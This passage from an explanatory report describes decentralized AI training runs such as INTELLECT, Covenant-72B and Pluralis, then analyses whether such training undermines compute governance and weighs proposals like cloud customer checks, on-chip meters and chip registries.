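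Prime Intellect trained INTELLECT-1 for 42 days on up to 14 nodes with eight H100 GPUs each, across three continents. Each node trained independently for 100 steps, or about 38 minutes, and then spent about 8 minutes exchanging updates to the model while its GPUs sat idle. Epoch AI estimates that the finished model was about as capable as Qwen2.5-Coder 1.5B, which has under a sixth as many parameters and which Alibaba trained with a similar amount of compute around the same time. Prime Intellect therefore used its compute reasonably well, although the model was no more capable than a much smaller one.

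Prime Intellect built its next model, INTELLECT-2, from Alibaba's QwQ-32B using reinforcement learning, a form of post-training in which a model attempts many problems and learns from the attempts that succeed. It suits scattered machines because most of the work is generating attempts, which a node can do without exchanging gradients with other nodes. The nodes that generated attempts used four times as much compute as those that updated the model. More than 800 nodes eventually took part, by Epoch AI's count. Contributors had to put up test crypto tokens, which had no real value, and could lose them for invalid work.

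Prime Intellect trained INTELLECT-3, a larger post-training project, in a centralized setting. Epoch AI thinks the project's success paves the way for larger decentralized runs of the same kind. The choice to train it centrally also suggests that even a company founded to decentralize training will use a data center when it wants the best result.

### Covenant-72B

Anthropic co-founder Jack Clark predicted in *Import AI 409* in April 2025 that someone would attempt a distributed training run of 70 to 100 billion parameters by that December. Covenant AI's Templar project began one in September, which produced Covenant-72B.

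Its method, SparseLoCo, combines the two approaches to saving bandwidth. Nodes train alone for 30 steps before each message, as in DiLoCo. Each node then divides its total change into blocks of 4,096 numbers and sends only the 64 largest in each block, keeping the rest for later rounds as DeMo does. Each number sent needs 12 bits for its position and 2 for its value, so a block takes 64 × 14 = 896 bits. Sending the full block at 32 bits per number would take 131,072 bits, or 146 times as many.

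Lidin and colleagues report that each round consisted of 20 minutes of computing and 70 seconds of communication, with downloads limited to 500 megabits per second. These figures are consistent only if the limit applied to each GPU rather than each node. A node had to download up to 20 messages of about 2 gigabytes each per round, which would take about ten minutes at 500 megabits per second. With that bandwidth for each of its eight GPUs, it would take a little over one minute. Covenant's nodes therefore probably had much faster connections than an ordinary home.

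Anyone could join Covenant without approval, so it needed a way to reject bad work. It uses a validator, a program that applies a node's update to the model and measures how much the loss falls on a small sample of the text assigned to the node and on a sample of other text. An update that lowers the loss more on the other text earns a negative score, since the node probably copied somebody else's work or ignored its assignment. The validator picks the best updates in each round, and contributors earn TAO, the crypto token of the Bittensor blockchain. Psyche has no working equivalent. Covenant's check is simpler than the one Nous proposed, because it tests whether an update is useful and doesn't require two computers to reproduce the same result.

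The run was open to anyone with at least eight of Nvidia's B200 GPUs, which cost upwards of $30,000 each. At least 70 participants contributed over the run, with about 17 in an average round. Fewer joined than planned, and the team had to stretch its learning-rate schedule to reach the intended number of tokens. All updates passed through storage run by one company, Cloudflare.

Covenant-72B is roughly as good as LLaMA-2-70B, though it used only a little over half the training compute. It scored slightly higher on MMLU and ARC-Easy and lower on the other five tests. Without annealing, it would have been three points behind on MMLU. After post-training, it beat LLaMA-2's chat version on mathematics and following instructions but did worse on a set of hard reasoning problems. LLaMA-2 dates from 2023, so Covenant-72B was nearly three years behind the best open models when it came out. Even so,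 it shows that training over the internet can produce a competent large model, which Consilience did not show.

### Pluralis and the use of home GPUs

In all the runs so far, each node needed enough memory for the whole model. Pluralis, a company founded by the machine-learning researcher Alexander Long, splits the model across nodes. Each node holds a few layers and passes its results to a node with the next ones. People can therefore contribute with consumer GPUs, and no participant has the full set of weights. Pluralis hopes that contributors will eventually share the revenue from a model that none of them can copy, whereas Nous aims to give the weights to everyone.

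The results that pass between layers are normally too large for home internet connections. Pluralis restricts them to a small set of directions chosen in advance, which shrinks them about a hundredfold. Nodes that hold the same layers also periodically average a small fraction of their parameters in the background.

In *Agora*, Avraham, Shevchenko and colleagues (2026) describe a 40-day run with 330 contributed nodes, most of them consumer GPUs. Nodes joined 669 times and left 607 times. Training was 63 percent as efficient as on centralized H100s, and the final loss was close to that of a centralized reference run. Nous never published a centralized reference run for Consilience.

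The run was open to the public, but Pluralis operated a central program that controlled who could enter, checked that their software was unmodified, and assigned them to layers. Contributors needed a connection of about 200 megabits per second. Pluralis also supplied the machines that did the averaging. Psyche's coordinator depends less on its creator in this respect, although Nous has so far chosen participants by hand.

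Pluralis-8B used less than a tenth of Consilience's compute. Among public pretraining runs over the internet, Covenant-72B appears to remain the largest.

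## Does decentralized training undermine compute governance?

Decentralized training does not yet undermine compute governance, the oversight of AI development through the chips and data centers it needs. The largest training runs over the internet are far below the main legal threshold, and Psyche depends on companies that a regulator could easily find. But compute governance is based on the assumption that anyone training a powerful model needs a large, visible data center, which is becoming less true.

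### Why regulators look to compute

Chips are easier to control than the other ingredients of AI. Anyone can copy a dataset or an algorithm, but a large training run needs a building full of hardware. *Distributed and Decentralised Training* (Kryś, Sharma and Egan, 2025) puts the power demand of the largest runs at well over 100 megawatts, enough for about 80,000 households. Few firms make advanced chips, so governments can restrict who buys them. Regulators can also count FLOP, which *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (Ansari, 2026) notes is a measurable proxy for capability.

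Training compute is a rough proxy for capability, since Consilience scored lower than models trained with far less compute. A compute threshold is therefore best used to identify models that deserve a closer look.

The EU's AI Act uses such a threshold, presuming that a general-purpose model has "high impact capabilities" if its training took more than 10²⁵ FLOP. The developer must then assess and reduce the model's risks to society and report serious incidents. The European Commission's *Article 51* page, which shows the law's text as of 27 July 2026, still gives that figure. The Commission can change the threshold, and can also apply the same rules to a model below it based on the model's capabilities. According to *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access* (Stan, 2026), the Commission has been able since 2 August 2026 to evaluate models, restrict access to them, and impose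 fines of up to 3 percent of global turnover or €15 million.

Training Consilience took 2.9 × 10²³ FLOP, about 1/35 of the 10²⁵ threshold. The full 20-trillion-token plan would have taken 4.8 × 10²⁴ FLOP, about half the threshold. A model of the same size would need about 42 trillion tokens to reach the threshold, which would take nearly nine years at the run's average speed.

Consilience did cross a lower threshold. The Commission's guidelines treat a model that generates language as general-purpose if its training took more than 10²³ FLOP, with exemptions for some open-source models, according to SCL's *European Commission issues guidance for general-purpose AI models under the AI Act* (2025). Crossing this threshold brings lighter duties and is not unusual. Epoch AI had identified at least 201 models above it, according to The Stack's *Not sure if you've developed a general purpose AI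 model or not*.

The upper threshold is more likely to rise than fall. In *AI model providers' outdated regulatory threshold a looming test*, Bertuzzi wrote in April 2026 that the threshold reflects the technology of 2023 and that tens of models would soon pass it. Ansari cites a recommendation to raise it to 10²⁶, which would put Consilience about 350 times below the threshold.

The EU counts the total compute used to train a model, so it makes no legal difference whether the chips are in one place or many. Decentralized training can more easily avoid rules about clusters. A US executive order of October 2023, which President Trump revoked in January 2025, required reports on clusters that exceeded 10²⁰ operations per second, or roughly 100,000 H100s, and had networking above 100 gigabits per second. Psyche's nodes communicate at about one gigabit per second, so they would not have counted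 as a cluster no matter how many joined.

Even a rule based on total compute requires someone to check the totals. Ansari points out that the EU, the US and the UK have all relied on developers' own figures and had no independent technical way to verify them.

### One company with many sites, or many owners

Kryś and colleagues separate two kinds of training that policy debates often confuse. In the first, which they call distributed training, one organization trains a model across several distant data centers, as OpenAI did for GPT-4.5 and Google did for Gemini 1.5. Companies do this mainly because it is hard to get several gigawatts of electricity in one place. Epoch AI's *Could decentralized training solve AI's power problem?* describes how a 10-gigawatt run could be split among a dozen sites spread over thousands of kilometers. Such a run would pose few new problems for a regulator, because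 every site would be enormous and one company would be responsible for all of them.

Kryś and colleagues define decentralized training as training in which a community supplies the machines and no central body coordinates them. They note that no project has fully achieved this. Psyche's test network only partly fits this definition, because the machines had various owners but Nous chose the owners and designed the run.

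The first risk Kryś and colleagues describe is that authorities may not notice a training run. An eight-GPU server draws about 10 kilowatts, a ten-thousandth of what a 100-megawatt site needs, and nothing about it looks unusual. A developer might also divide a run among several cloud companies so that none sees the whole, which the paper calls compute structuring. Under EU law the run's total compute would still count, but no cloud company could work it out from its own records, so companies would have to share information to spot the pattern. Kryś and colleagues are unsure how likely anyone is to try this.

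Decentralized training could also make a run harder to shut down. A government can order a data center to switch off, but it has no obvious place to intervene in a network that automatically replaces lost machines. Anyone can keep a copy of a finished model with open weights, but running a large model for many users takes specialized hardware, most of it in data centers that a government can reach. A network that both trained and ran models on scattered machines would remove that remaining control.

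The third risk is proliferation, the spread of advanced capabilities to many more people. Post-training makes this easier because much of it can be done over slow connections, as INTELLECT-2 showed. Kryś and colleagues think this lets people with consumer hardware contribute to advanced models. Post-training also makes thresholds based on pretraining compute less reliable, since a group can start from a strong open model and add abilities for a small fraction of the original cost. Hermes 4.3 is an example of this approach, though it is not a dangerous model.

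Kryś and colleagues also give reasons not to overstate these risks. Low-communication methods let a training run use chips in separate locations, but the run still needs at least as many chips. Large companies can adopt any method that works well and apply it to far more hardware. Export controls still matter because a country with few advanced chips cannot make up the shortage by connecting them differently.

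Decentralization may have benefits too. Like Nous, Kryś and colleagues see shared models as a possible check on concentrated power. They add that hospitals, carmakers or individuals might contribute to training without handing over private data, because nodes can train on it locally. Alexander Long of Pluralis goes further, arguing in his *Position Paper* on the "no-off problem" that decentralized training reduces the risk from frontier models. His company has a commercial interest in the idea, and Kryś and colleagues say its supporters have no clear solution to the missing off-switch. Wider ownership may prevent one company from abusing a model, but it doesn't help anyone stop a model that has already proved harmful.

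### How far behind are internet runs?

In December 2025, Epoch AI estimated that the largest decentralized pretraining runs had used about 1,000 times less compute than frontier models such as xAI's Grok 4. The biggest active network, Covenant AI's Templar, was about 300 times slower than the largest data centers.

Decentralized runs had been growing about 20-fold a year since 2020, compared with fivefold for frontier models. If both trends held, the gap would shrink by a factor of four each year, and a thousandfold gap would close in about five years (4⁵ is 1,024). Epoch AI estimates five and a half years, which would be mid-2031, just after the decade ends. The timing depends heavily on whether decentralized projects can find enough machines to keep growing.

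Epoch AI looked at two precedents. Folding@home, a project in which volunteers lent their computers to simulate proteins, peaked at 2.43 × 10¹⁸ FLOP per second. Over 100 days (8.64 million seconds), that comes to

2.43 × 10¹⁸ × 8.64 × 10⁶ ≈ 2 × 10²⁵ FLOP

This is about the scale of GPT-4 and twice the EU's threshold. The figure is optimistic, because protein simulations divide into independent pieces far more easily than training does, and real training runs use well under half of a chip's peak speed. Templar was already running at more than a third of Folding@home's peak, so a volunteer network on that scale would be less than three times as fast.

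Bitcoin is the more ambitious precedent, with miners who own about $30 billion of equipment. Their chips cannot train AI, but the same money would buy a gigawatt-scale AI data center, enough for a training run of 3 × 10²⁷ FLOP. Bitcoin shows how much hardware strangers will buy for a shared network that pays them. Psyche has no working payment system, so Bitcoin is a poor guide to how it might grow.

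Epoch AI concluded from these cases that networks could grow 30- to 3,000-fold, which would sustain the current pace for three to six years, but that they were unlikely to gather frontier amounts of compute this decade. Plenty of hardware exists in principle, since the largest data centers hold less than 2 percent of the world's AI chips. But most owners have better uses for their chips, and the biggest companies can build data centers that are more efficient than any network.

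Growth has been much slower since then. Covenant-72B, apparently still the largest public run, used only about 1.7 times as much compute as Consilience. Had the record kept growing 20-fold a year, it would have risen more than fiftyfold between August 2025 and December 2026. If frontier runs kept growing fivefold a year, the gap between them and the largest internet run is now closer to 3,000-fold than 1,000-fold. A single large run could restore the trend, but internet training is falling further behind.

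A regulator may care less about the frontier than about whether a model passes some fixed level of danger. Developers need less compute each year to reach a given level of ability, so a decentralized network could eventually train a model capable of serious harm while remaining far behind the leaders. Epoch AI argues that decentralized projects limit which models a government can regulate if enforcement depends on finding large data centers.

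But the same progress also lets a small private cluster train such a model, and people can already download models much better than Covenant-72B. Decentralized training would matter more if companies such as Alibaba stopped publishing their weights, because a network might then be the main source of new open models.

### What a regulator could reach in Psyche

Psyche's test network gives authorities several points of contact. Some of them would disappear if Nous made the network permissionless, as it has promised.

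| Point of contact | Test network | Permissionless network |
|---|---|---|
| Nous Research | Chooses the model, the text and the participants | Would answer for its own runs, but perhaps not for other people's |
| Participants | Nous screens them | Anyone could join under a self-generated identity |
| Data centers | Supply the GPUs for the known runs | Would remain while nodes need data-center hardware |
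| Solana ledger | Lists participants and the state of the run | Would remain, but without a company that knows who they are |
| Saved models | Nodes upload them to Hugging Face | Would remain, though nodes can also copy the model from one another |

Nous itself matters most for compute governance because it is an American company with large investors and business customers, so it has a lot to lose by ignoring a legal order. It can also stop a training run, as it did when it moved on from Consilience.

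The ledger is more useful for watching a run than for stopping it. A regulator could see that a run existed and how many nodes had joined, and could estimate its compute if the model's size and number of steps were public. But no single operator can erase the coordinator, and Nous Research advertises the network as "censorship-resistant". Getting Hugging Face to remove a saved model would slow new nodes down but would not end the run.

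Even if the network were open to everyone, its participants might not be anonymous hobbyists. Covenant admitted anyone, but each participant needed eight data-center GPUs, and the companies that own or rent out such machines have addresses, contracts and bank accounts. Pluralis used home GPUs, but a central program controlled admission. A network with open entry, home hardware and no central operator would be far harder to regulate than Psyche, and no public run of any size has combined all three.

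The legal question might be harder than the technical one. The AI Act places its duties on a model's provider. Nous was plainly the provider of Consilience, but if strangers started a run with Psyche's public code, it might be unclear which of them was the provider.

### Proposals and their weaknesses

The most practical proposal is for cloud companies to check who their large customers are, much as banks do. In a version Ansari describes, the cloud company counts each customer's chip-hours and issues a warning as the total approaches a threshold, without looking at the customer's data or code. The 2023 executive order set a precedent by requiring identity checks on foreign customers. But a customer refused by one company can go to another, and the checks miss people who own their machines. The checks also fit Psyche badly, because a limit low enough to flag a single eight-GPU node would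 cover many ordinary businesses and university laboratories.

Cloud companies could also use software that recognizes AI training from its pattern of power and network use. Ansari reports 95 percent accuracy in tests with cooperative users. Accuracy falls when a run spans several providers, and nobody has systematically tested the software against people trying to fool it.

Other proposals would build the meter into the chip, where it would count FLOP and could stop the chip when its owner reached a licensed limit. Nvidia's H100 already has performance counters, but Nvidia designed them to find faults, and Ansari considers them weak protection against a determined owner. A more secure design would add thousands of small security circuits that together take up less than 1 percent of the chip. There is no working prototype of a secure meter. Ansari cites an estimate of 18 months to four years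 for development and another four years for wide deployment. If work had begun in 2026, the meters would be common between about 2031 and 2034, at or after the time when Epoch AI's trend lines cross.

Meters would also not cover the millions of existing AI chips, including the idle hardware that Psyche was meant to use. A meter on one chip cannot show which other chips are training the same model, so someone would still have to add up the totals. And few governments would welcome chips that a foreign power could monitor or switch off.

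Treaty proposals would require countries to register and inspect all clusters above a certain size. *Does Distributed Training Undermine Compute Governance?* (Rahman, 2026) finds that determined developers could exceed the thresholds with hardware that escapes monitoring, although the extra cost makes this unattractive today. Rahman recommends tracking individual chips, protecting whistleblowers, examining companies' accounts, and setting cluster limits by memory as well as computing speed. The memory limit suits systems like Psyche, where every node must hold the whole model. Rahman concludes that chip registries, combined with inspections and ordinary intelligence work, could make it possible to monitor distributed training again.

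These measures depend less on unproven technology than on-chip meters do, but they require more from governments. Lower cluster limits mean more inspections of harmless users, and a registry works only if the countries that make and buy most of the chips take part. Ansari adds that the concentration of chipmaking in a few firms, which makes hardware controls feasible, may not last. He suggests holding treaty hardware to the same standard as nuclear inspection equipment, which has to reveal tampering but need not make it impossible.

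Kryś and colleagues suggest instead using the time that decentralized training's slow progress allows for more research on making society resilient to widely available, capable AI. If decentralized models stay well behind the frontier and defenses improve quickly enough, they argue, governments may not need to intervene in decentralized training. This approach would work better against threats such as cyberattacks, where defenders can use the strongest models first, than against biological weapons, where a defense may take years to develop and distribute.
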